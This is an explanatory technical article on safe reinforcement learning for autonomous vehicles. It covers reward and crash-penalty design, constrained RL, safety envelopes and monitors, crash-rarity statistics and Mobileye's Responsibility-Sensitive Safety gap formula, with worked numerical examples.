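# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: formal safety envelopes and rare hazardous states

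## The learned driver, the safety envelope and the monitor

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles try to train driving software by trial and error without letting the errors happen on the road. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a program by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it towards higher scores. The method suits driving because a journey is a long series of small decisions whose consequences arrive later, and nobody can write down the right answer for each of them. But the program has to learn from mistakes, and fatal crashes are both intolerable and, per mile, extremely rare. Engineers have therefore added conventional software that limits what the learned part of the car can do.

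### From sensors to brakes

An automated driving system repeats a cycle many times a second. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides this cycle into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns camera images, radar echoes and laser-scanner returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a way of carrying it out. Acting converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Prediction, which comes between sensing and planning, estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It is difficult because other drivers respond to what the car does, so the forecast depends partly on a plan the car has not yet made.

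A policy, the learned function that maps what the car perceives to what it does next, can sit at several points in this chain. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some of the policies in those papers output throttle and steering directly, while others choose from a short list of manoeuvres and leave the execution to ordinary controllers. Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, combine the two approaches in a network that chooses left, right or stay, and the accelerations to go with that choice. They do this because a car driving level with a neighbour at the same speed will never find room to change lanes unless it first speeds up or slows down, so a lane-change rule that cannot alter the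 speed will keep blocking the change. They have tested the idea only in simulation.

Where the policy sits in the driving software determines what other software can check. If the policy outputs an acceleration, a second program can compare that value with a limit before it reaches the brakes. If the policy outputs "overtake", the car is committed for several seconds, and the check has to cover that whole period. In both cases, sensing errors affect the policy. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, neither the policy nor any check that reads the same list can detect the omission from that list.

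Developers also restrict the whole system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. A robotaxi's ODD might be certain districts of one city, below a certain speed, with no snow. A crash rate measured in one ODD is very weak evidence of the crash rate in another.

### Learning to follow another car

Car-following is the simplest driving task that still includes all the parts of RL. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to follow the car ahead on the I-24 motorway near Nashville while damping stop-and-go waves and saving fuel for everyone behind.

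The *state* is the situation at a given moment. The policy receives the part of it that a car can measure or download: the car's own speed now and over the last half second, the speed of the car in front, the bumper-to-bumper gap, and estimates of traffic speed up to a kilometre ahead. It also receives the smallest and largest gaps that the surrounding software permits. The *action* is an acceleration between −3 and +1.5 m/s², held for one second during training. These limits are a design choice; *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) allows its car-following policy −5 to +5 m/s², with a new decision every tenth of a second.

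The *reward* is the score for each step. With the coefficients that Lichtlé and colleagues settled on, it is

$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} \;-\; 0.02\,a^2 \;-\; 0.6\,[\text{gap out of range}] \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average fuel consumption of the car and the 24 simulated vehicles behind it, $a$ the acceleration, $h$ the gap and $v$ the car's own speed. The bracket equals 1 when the gap lies outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise, and the last term drops out when the gap or the speed is very small. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), where the permitted gap runs from 30 to 180 m. Braking gently at 1 m/s² with a gap of 60 m costs 0.03 before fuel. With a gap of 25 m the surrounding software brakes at the full 3 m/s², and the same second costs 0.78. Nothing in the formula refers to a crash. The penalty for a bad gap stands in for it.

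Small choices in a reward affect how the car learns to drive. *AEGIS* (2025) bases one reward term on the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. A gap of 1.9 seconds scores +1.9, and a gap of 2.1 seconds scores −2.1. This term alone therefore favors driving exactly two seconds behind the car ahead, where a slightly longer gap drops the score from about +2 to about −2.

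An *episode* is one run of the task, which here lasts 50 seconds, or 50 decisions. Some designs can end it early. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) describes a 110-second car-following episode that stops if the cars collide or the gap reaches 400 m. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Lichtlé and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.999, so a reward 50 seconds away keeps 95% of its weight. At 0.9 it would keep about 0.5%, and the benefit of braking early for a distant queue would have almost no effect on the return.

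The policy is a small neural network with four layers of 64 units and a little over 13,000 adjustable weights. The training method, proximal policy optimization, runs a batch of episodes and uses a second network to estimate the return each state normally leads to. It then makes actions more likely if they did better than the estimate and less likely if they did worse. Delavari and colleagues explain that the method does not reward shifting an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, typically 10% or 20%, which stops a lucky batch from ruining a policy that worked. Lichtlé and colleagues ran 2,500 such rounds in about six hours on 90 processors. In simulated traffic where 4% of the vehicles used the finished policy, fuel savings exceeded 15% on stretches with many stop-and-go waves.

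At the 100 episodes per round that the paper gives, those six hours contain about 3,500 hours of driving. This speed and safety are the main reasons to train in simulation, since the network's output is close to random early in training and would endanger other drivers on a motorway. More than 80% of the CARLA studies use methods that learn from experience alone, with no model of how traffic behaves, and Delavari and colleagues note that such methods often need a lot of data. A simulator also lets engineers choose what the network learns from. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on just four recorded trajectories, chosen because they contained waves, so that the network would not spend hours of training on free-flowing traffic.

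The drawback is that the policy learns the simulator's traffic, which in this case was a single lane where nobody cut in. The researchers added lane changes only for the evaluation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more serious objection. A simulator may predict one policy's crash rate very accurately and still fail for the next, because the new policy might, once in a hundred million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulated drivers never show. Policies trained in simulation have still been tested on real roads. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtle and colleagues (2025) scaled up controllers from this line of work to a highway test with 100 vehicles.

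### Envelope, monitor and fallback

Three devices keep a learned driver out of trouble, and people who write about them often blur them together.

A *safety envelope* is the set of situations from which a crash can still be avoided if stated assumptions about other road users hold. It is a mathematical definition and does not itself control the car. For example, a driver on the motorway is inside the envelope if they stay far enough back to stop even when the car in front brakes as hard as its tyres allow. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the assumption about braking fails and the guarantee no longer holds. No envelope covers every situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in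 one.

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks during driving whether a stated rule or assumption still holds. A dashboard ice warning is one example. It lights up when the air nears freezing, because the driver's usual estimate of stopping distance may then be wrong, but it does not apply the brakes.

A *fallback controller* is a simpler, separately verified controller that takes over when another part of the system triggers it. Automatic emergency braking works in a similar way. A human drives, and a much simpler program applies the brakes if a collision looks imminent. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that US regulators have postponed the deadline for fitting automatic emergency braking to all new light vehicles by two years. They estimate that the rule would prevent 362 deaths once fully in force.

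The devices fail in different ways. An envelope is wrong when an assumption behind it is wrong. A monitor can fail to detect when intervention is needed, or raise so many false alarms that the car becomes useless. The car can still crash if a fallback controller works perfectly but takes over too late.

Lichtlé and colleagues wrapped their policy in a few lines of code that act as a rough version of all three. The code computes the time to collision using a slightly inflated value for the car's own speed. If the result is six seconds or less, it discards the policy's output and brakes at 3 m/s². The paper describes these numbers as heuristic. With both cars at 30 m/s, the rule triggers braking at a gap of 30 m. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on a dry road, it stops in 56 m. The follower, braking at 3 m/s² with no delay, needs 150 m but has only 86 m.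 It hits the car in front after about three and a half seconds, at a closing speed of 17 m/s. At that initial gap and speed, the rule prevents a collision only if the leader brakes at no more than 3.75 m/s².

Deriving a safety envelope means specifying how hard the lead vehicle might brake and how slowly the following vehicle might react, then solving for the safe gap between them. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe distances and of the response required when a distance becomes unsafe, gives an explicit formula for this gap.

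### Faults and unsafe decisions

A car can do something dangerous even when all of this equipment is working perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore distinguish *functional safety* from *nominal safety*. Functional safety is protection against hardware failures and software bugs, such as a dead radar, a memory error or a brake command that never arrives. Car makers have long-established standards for it. Nominal safety concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when every component works as designed. If a car pulls out in front of a motorcycle that its sensors measured correctly, its decision is unsafe even though no component has failed.

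The distinction matters more for a learned policy than for hand-written code. An engineer can sometimes trace a bad decision in ordinary software to a line that is plainly a bug, but a neural network can make a bad decision even when every weight holds exactly the value that training gave it. Duplication, the usual remedy for faults, doesn't help either, because a second computer running the same policy on the same inputs will make the same unsafe choice. Protection against unsafe decisions has to come from something built differently, such as a limit derived from physics or a controller that shares no code with the policy.

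### How rare a fatal crash is

The benchmark is the human driver, and deaths are rare per mile driven. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025. That is 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 91 million miles, down from 1.19 per 100 million the year before. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a newer estimate of 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. Both estimates are provisional, but the full-year rate is the better benchmark because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

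Death rates also vary widely around the national average. By the regulator's 2025 estimates, Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59. A self-driving fleet confined to quiet, dry streets could have a lower death rate than the national average without being safer than the people who drive there, so any comparison has to use human drivers in the same ODD.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a rounder figure for human driving, one fatality per million hours. At their assumed 30 mph, that is one per 30 million miles, about three times the current official rate. They argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatality per billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

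The car-following policy's 3,500 simulated hours of training would cover less than 300,000 miles even at the simulator's top speed throughout. Based on the official rate, that is less than one three-hundredth of the distance human drivers cover, on average, for each death. A learner that encountered fatal crashes only as often as they occur in real traffic would almost certainly finish this training without seeing one.

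A development team faces the resulting problems in roughly this order. It first decides how a crash should count in the reward. Because no reward can guarantee safety, it then derives an envelope from assumptions about braking and reaction times, and turns traffic law into tests that a computer can run on positions and speeds. It enforces these limits on the learner with a *shield*, software that blocks actions that would take the vehicle outside the envelope, and a fallback controller for when the policy has no safe action. Training then requires dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic. The remaining crash rate is too low to measure by driving alone, so estimating it is a separate statistical problem. The estimate goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That argument can then be checked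 against the record of fleets already on public roads.

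## Putting crash avoidance into the learning objective

Engineers can handle crash avoidance in several ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward when the car crashes, or leave the reward unchanged and cap the expected number of crashes. They can also keep crash avoidance out of the learning and use separate software to block any dangerous motion the policy outputs. A penalty is the easiest to program, but it has to be enormous to work, which makes the policy very hard to train.

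### How large a penalty has to be

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, published a year before their formal safety model, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) use an overtaking manoeuvre to show how a crash penalty affects expected return. An episode without a crash earns a return between −1, if the car stays stuck behind the other vehicle, and +1, if it overtakes smoothly. A crash earns $-r$. If the policy crashes with probability $p$, crashes contribute $-pr$ to its expected return.

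Compare a policy that crashes with probability $p$ and otherwise drives perfectly with one that never crashes and never overtakes. Their expected returns are $1-p-pr$ and $-1$. The timid policy scores higher only if

$$r > \frac{2}{p} - 1 .$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the requirement as $r \gg 1/p$, where $r$ is the penalty for a crash and $p$ is the probability of a crash in an episode. To limit crashes to one in a million episodes, the penalty must be much larger than one million.

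A penalty of 100 is 100 times the best possible return of 1, but with $p = 10^{-6}$ it lowers the expected return by only 0.0001. Suppose a bolder policy completes one more overtake in every 1,000 attempts and crashes ten times as often. The extra overtakes add about 0.002 to the expected return and the extra crashes subtract 0.0009, so training favors the bolder policy. With $r = 10^7$, the extra crashes subtract 90, and training strongly discourages them.

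The large penalty has a statistical price. The variance of the return $R$ is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Crashes alone contribute $pr^2$ to the mean square, and the mean itself can be no further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - \bigl(pr + (1-p)\bigr)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2 .$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10^7$, the first term is $10^8$ and the second is about 121, so the standard deviation is about 10,000. The standard error of an average over $n$ episodes is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about $10^8$ episodes to reduce the error to 1. An error of 1 is still large, because a perfect overtake and no overtake differ by only 2. By comparison, the car-following policy on the I-24 trained on about 250,000 episodes.

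Training also needs the gradient of the average return, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights. The basic method multiplies each episode's return by the weight change that would make that episode's actions more likely, then averages over a batch. With 100 episodes in a batch, 9,999 out of 10,000 batches contain no crash and provide no direct information about crashing. In the remaining batch, the crash adds a term of about −10,000,000, which far outweighs the other terms.

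Engineers usually reduce this kind of noise by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return like the one the second network supplied for the car-following policy. In this example the average return is about −10, so after subtraction an ordinary episode counts for about +10 and a crash still counts for about −10,000,000. A better baseline would predict low returns in states that often lead to crashes, but it would have to learn those predictions from crashes, which are almost absent from the data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the baseline would be as noisy as the return itself.

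They add that a learner has to sample about $1/p$ episodes, on average, before its first crash, and they treat this as a lower limit for any algorithm that optimizes expected return. The limit depends on the assumptions that episodes occur at their natural frequency and that the learner can detect danger only by crashing. In much of the later work, researchers try to relax one of these assumptions.

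### The penalties in published work

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the penalties researchers had chosen. In seven of the nine published reward functions they could test, driving well until a crash halfway to the destination scored higher than leaving the car parked.

They also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score under each reward function. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores +1, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −100. The break-even point is 100 completed trips per crash, so driving scores better than parking as long as the car crashes less than about once per 1,000 km. Even under the strictest of the nine published functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score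 at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, and the sample is now more than five years old.

Designers choose low penalties because a high one can teach a novice policy to stop moving. A policy early in training might crash in one episode out of ten. With a penalty of $10^7$, its expected return is about −1,000,000, and the quickest way to improve it is to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. Both approaches help a novice policy get moving, but they don't remove the variance at the end of training, when the penalty is largest and crashes are rarest.

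The penalty written in the reward can also differ from the one the policy effectively faces. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) sets a collision penalty of 100 and a reward of 12 for every time step the car survives. If a collision ends the episode, the car also loses its future survival rewards. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an unbroken stream of those rewards is worth 1,200, which is twelve times the explicit penalty but still far too little to deter a one-in-a-million crash.

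### The curse of rarity

A moderate penalty avoids the huge variance, but it leaves the few useful samples hard to pick out from ordinary driving. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) proves a result about this problem for deep learning in general. Let $Y$ be one component of the gradient from a single sample, and let $B$ be the set of safety-critical samples. The rarity $\rho$ of $B$ is the negative base-10 logarithm of its probability, so events that occur once in a million samples have rarity 6.

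The theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient from the same $n$ samples. The usual estimate averages all of them. The alternative replaces every normal sample's contribution with zero and still divides by $n$. The theorem has two conditions:

- Normal samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, though individual ones may push it either way.
- The squared size of the gradient is unrelated to whether a sample is safety-critical, so that $E[Y^2 \cdot 1_B] = E[Y^2]\cdot 10^{-\rho}$, where $1_B$ equals 1 for a safety-critical sample and 0 otherwise.

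Under the first condition both estimates are correct on average. With the second added,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all samples}) \;\ge\; 10^{\rho}\;\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical samples only}).$$

To prove this, let $\mu$ be the true gradient. The variance per sample of the critical-only estimate is $10^{-\rho}E[Y^2] - \mu^2$. This is no larger than $10^{-\rho}(E[Y^2]-\mu^2)$, which is $10^{-\rho}$ times the variance per sample of the usual estimate. At rarity 6, including the normal samples therefore multiplies the variance by at least a million. The normal samples cancel out on average, but each one adds noise, and there are about a million of them for every useful sample.

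The result is a ratio, so Liu and Feng can conclude that the variance itself grows exponentially with rarity only if the variance of the critical-only estimate does not shrink at the same pace. If gradients keep a fixed size, it does shrink at that pace, because fewer of the $n$ samples count. The variance of the usual estimate then stays about the same while the true gradient falls towards zero. Training suffers in both cases, because the true gradient becomes tiny relative to the noise.

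Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly in practice. If normal samples contribute a little on average, discarding them introduces a small bias but still removes a great deal of noise. Their example is a program that learns to control surrounding cars to make a test vehicle crash, and it learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. A policy that also has to handle fuel economy and comfort learns about those mostly from normal driving, so the first condition holds at best for the part of its gradient that concerns crashes.

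The second condition is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. A crash penalty violates it by making crash gradients larger than normal ones. Suppose normal gradients have size 1 and crashes have rarity 6. If crash gradients are 100 times larger, discarding normal driving reduces the variance by a factor of about 100 instead of a million. If they are $10^7$ times larger, the factor drops to about 1, because nearly all the variance now comes from the crashes themselves.

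The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer of the events it still has to learn from. Detecting that an update has halved the crash probability, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 2,400 episodes under each policy if the probability falls from 1% to 0.5%, but about 24 million if it falls from one in a million to one in two million. Discarding normal samples does not create more crashes, so engineers also need ways to produce more dangerous events in simulation.

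### Capping the expected number of crashes

In constrained RL, engineers give crashes their own account. The car collects a reward $r_t$ and a separate *cost* $c_t$ at each step, and the policy has to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d ,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost over an episode. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a crash ends the episode, then without discounting $J_c$ is simply the probability of a crash. The limit $d$ therefore has a plain meaning, which a penalty of 100 does not.

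Most algorithms solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price for each unit of cost. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the usual form:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises if the measured cost exceeds the engineer's chosen limit $d$ and falls otherwise. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one policy with reward 90 and cost 12 and another with reward 70 and cost 5, under a cost limit of 8. Ordinary RL would select the first policy because it has the higher reward, but only the second is within the limit. The two score equally when $90 - 12\lambda = 70 - 5\lambda$, so the second scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.9.

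The multiplier can rise only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so a constrained learner may crash many times during training even if it ends up within $d$. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy could satisfy it by driving very cautiously on straight roads even if it drives badly at one kind of junction. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) addresses this by giving each state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$. But a multiplier for a particular junction needs crash data from that junction, where crashes are even rarer than they are overall.

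Setting $d$ to $10^{-6}$ brings back the sampling problem. If the policy crashes at exactly that rate, 9,999 out of 10,000 batches of 100 episodes contain no crash, and the other has a measured crash rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore falls by tiny amounts for a very long time and then jumps. In the overtaking example, $\lambda$ also has to replace the penalty $r$, so it may have to reach the millions. But with a multiplier learning rate of 0.001 and the plain update rule, a batch with one crash raises it by only 0.00001.

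Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, also write that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations, mainly because cost signals are sparse, and that learning becomes harder as violations become rarer. Zhang and colleagues add that the multiplier is prone to large oscillations. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests with different cost limits and multiplier learning rates, and warns that simplistic or overly relaxed limits can easily produce reckless driving.

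### Costs that arrive before the crash

Engineers can give the learner more feedback by penalizing danger as well as crashes. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is a common measure of danger. It changes at every step, so the policy gets feedback even on journeys that end safely. Near misses also outnumber crashes by a thousand to one in simulated testing, according to Henry Liu in University of Michigan Engineering's *self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite av algorithm training* (2026). At that ratio, a learner whose policy crashes once in a million episodes would have a near miss about once in a thousand.

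However, time to collision is not a direct measure of crash risk. A car closing on another at 1 m/s from 5 m away has a time to collision of five seconds, and so does a car closing at 25 m/s from 125 m. The first needs to brake at 0.1 m/s² to avoid contact and the second at 2.5 m/s², but a cost based on time to collision is the same for both. The cost is zero when two cars travel at 30 m/s with a 5 m gap, because the gap is not closing. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does nothing, they collide after 1.1 seconds.

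Distance-based costs have their own gaps. The following-distance cost that Zhang and colleagues use is

$$5\left(1 - \tanh\frac{x}{0.5\,v}\right)$$

for a car at most 50 m ahead in roughly the same lane, where $x$ is the distance and $v$ the learner's own speed. At 15 m/s it charges 1.2 per step at a distance of 7.5 m and 0.18 at 15 m. The speed of the car ahead does not appear, so being 15 m behind a stationary car costs the same as being 15 m behind one that is pulling away. The researchers also limit braking to 1.5 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 75 m to stop. The cost is zero beyond 50 m. The policy can learn to brake earlier only because training also estimates the costs that will follow later.

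Researchers have tried to design costs that account for danger further ahead. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) bases the cost on an estimate of whether the car can still stay safe, given its dynamics and possible disturbances. The cost grows with the severity of the violation, so the learner can distinguish a slight violation from a position from which the car can't recover, which a yes-or-no signal wouldn't allow. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) instead gives the policy a learned forecast of future violations. In tests on two large driving data sets, Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan, this raised success rates and lowered costs, but the benefit depended on the training algorithm and the data set.

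All these substitutes change the meaning of the limit $d$. A limit of one near miss per thousand episodes corresponds to one crash per million only while there are a thousand near misses for every crash, and training against near misses may change that ratio. The policy could learn to avoid whatever the formula counts as a near miss without reducing the crashes that happen without one. Knox and colleagues warn more generally that strongly optimizing something merely correlated with good driving can make the driving worse. Engineers can look for this by tracking whether crashes fall along with the substitute cost.

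### Results from constrained driving studies

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) with a version that adds a Lagrange multiplier, training both on the same tasks. The car sees its six nearest neighbors within 200 m and, on the harder routes, chooses an acceleration and a lane change. The cost is 1 for a collision and 1 for running a red light. They trained each method from five random starting points, for 2,000 episodes on a long route with unsignalled junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, and for 1,000 episodes on the other tasks.

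Their own method adds a learned model that forecasts how other vehicles will respond. It computes a risk score that gives the predicted collision cost a weight of 0.9 and the model's uncertainty a weight of 0.1, and caps the expected score a few steps ahead at 0.5. The score is another dense substitute, and its cap is not a crash probability. The test collision rates were as follows:

| Method | Two signalled junctions, dense traffic | Long mixed route |
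|---|---|---|
| Rule-based car-following | 3% | 32% |
| SAC | 26% | 24% |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 21% | 17% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 3% | 5% |

The multiplier helped a little. On the long route it cut collisions by seven percentage points, but the standard deviations of the two results were 13 and 12 points. The forecasting model made a much larger difference, although at the signalled junctions it only matched the simple rule-based driver on collisions. The paper's text puts the new method's collision rate on the long route below 1%, but its table gives 5%.

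Training itself was far from safe. On the long route, plain SAC averaged 556 collisions, the version with a multiplier 454 and the new method 284. That is tolerable in a simulator, but it also makes the study very different from cases where crashes are too rare to learn from. Even when a policy crashes on only one trip in twenty, there are still plenty of examples.

Other results are less consistent. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests a constrained version of proximal policy optimization that also uses signals from a vision–language model, a network that interprets images through text. In the MetaDrive simulator, adding these signals lowered the rate of catastrophic outcomes by 12.2 percentage points on the hardest setting, over ten training runs. On the medium setting, there was no detectable difference over five runs. On the easiest, the rate rose by 18.7 points,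 with increases in all three runs. The settings differed in both traffic density and map size, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. In a second simulator, the rates were 13.2% without the signals and 12.7% with them, a difference well within the noise.

In the same study, no method completed even one stage of the route on a racing-circuit task, and cost was related to the distance travelled. A policy could record a low cost by barely moving, so the researchers did not treat lower costs as evidence of safety. Readers of any constrained RL result should check the completion rate alongside the cost.

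Zhang and colleagues report the best collision result, with none in 50 new simulated scenarios covering 600 km. They fix $\lambda$ at 1 and adjust the direction of each update instead. Training computes one gradient for reward and one for cost. When the two conflict, following either makes the other objective worse, so the algorithm searches near their weighted sum for a direction that improves the worse-off objective as much as possible. Their training curves compare this method only with the same algorithm without the adjustment, not with an adjustable multiplier. Driving 600 km without a collision is also statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one per 200 km.

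### Learning the manoeuvre and constraining the trajectory

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no adjustment to the reward would solve the problem and that crash avoidance had to sit outside the learner. They split the driving policy in two. A learned part turns the situation into *Desires*, which describe what the car should try to do. A conventional planner then searches for a trajectory that fits the Desires as well as possible and satisfies hard constraints. In their notation,

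$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi_\theta^{(D)},$$

where only the Desires policy $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$ has weights $\theta$ to train, and the trajectory planner $\pi^{(T)}$ stays fixed.

Their example is a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many need to cross to the other side within a short stretch of road. The Desires consist of a target speed, a lateral position in half-lane steps, and a label for every other car: give way to it, take way from it, or keep an offset from it. The planner turns each of these into a cost. For a car labelled "give way", the trajectory should reach the crossing point at least half a second after that car. If it arrives only 0.2 seconds after, the cost is 0.3. The policy can output Desires for an aggressive merge, but the planner must reject any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at nearly the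 same time.

If the constraints work, the learner no longer needs a crash penalty. Its returns stay between −1 and +1, so their variance is at most 1 instead of $10^8$. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.01 then takes at most 10,000 episodes.

The length of the episode adds further noise, because the variance of the gradient grows with the number of decisions, and the merge takes about 250 at ten a second. With eight other cars, there are also 45,927 combinations of lateral position and labels, before any choice of speed. The policy therefore follows an *options graph*, a tree-like sequence of small choices. It first decides whether to change lanes, then whether to go, push towards the lane marking or wait, then how to adjust its speed, and finally how to label each car. Once the policy has chosen to go, the labels can be evaluated over two or three seconds, or 20 to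 30 decisions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the small networks in the graph to imitate human drivers, then improved them in simulation. Two groups of simulated cars alternated for ten rounds, one learning while the other drove with a fixed policy. Because the human driving data and the sensing, simulation and planning software were proprietary, they called the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They published videos but no crash rate or comparison with another method. The argument for the split therefore rests almost entirely on the variance calculation.

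Later systems use similar divisions. *LA-RL* (2025) describes a highway policy with a collision reward of only −2, while the constant in its reward for overtaking is 5. The collision penalty can be this small because a planner beneath the policy looks two seconds ahead and applies its own distance limits. When no trajectory satisfies every limit, the planner can exceed some of them by using *slack*, which adds a weighted penalty to the trajectory's score. Slack turns the limits back into penalties, but the planner applies them to a trajectory it has calculated and does not have to learn from crashes.

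Hard constraints can also fail when forecasts are wrong or the plan covers too short a time. In the 2016 design, the planner checks its trajectory against those it predicts for other cars, so a wrong prediction can let a dangerous trajectory through. The plan covers ten points a tenth of a second apart. If the car is travelling at 16 m/s with a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, and the constraint only rules out contact, a plan to hold that speed for one second passes the check because it ends 4 m short of the obstacle. With a new plan every tenth of a second, the planner first detects the conflict when the obstacle is 15.2 m away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 16 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. To prevent this, the planner needs a constraint that leaves enough stopping distance at the end of the plan, based on how hard each vehicle can brake.

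## Deriving a formal safety envelope

Mobileye's RSS model is one way to calculate how much stopping distance a planner needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five basic driving rules: don't run into the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, slow down where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. They translate these rules into conditions on positions, speeds and accelerations that a computer can check at any moment.

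### The gap to the car ahead

Suppose two cars are driving in one lane, the rear one at speed $v_r$ and the front one at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up. RSS models this case with four parameters. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$, which is larger than $b_{\min}$.

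During the response time the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. A car braking at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops, which gives the braking distance of each car. The gap has to cover the difference between the distances the two cars travel:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+ ,$$

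where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Take both cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and a maximum of 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 10.4 m during the response time and reaches 21.5 m/s, then needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is 43.2 m, or about 2.2 seconds of driving. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

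| Change to the assumptions | Required gap at 20 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m | 2.2 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 62.6 m | 3.1 s |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68.2 m | 3.4 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 23.9 m | 1.2 s |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate during the response time | 35.0 m | 1.8 s |

The extra half second of response time adds 19.5 m. Ten metres of that is the distance travelled in half a second at 20 m/s, and most of the rest comes from starting to brake at a higher speed.

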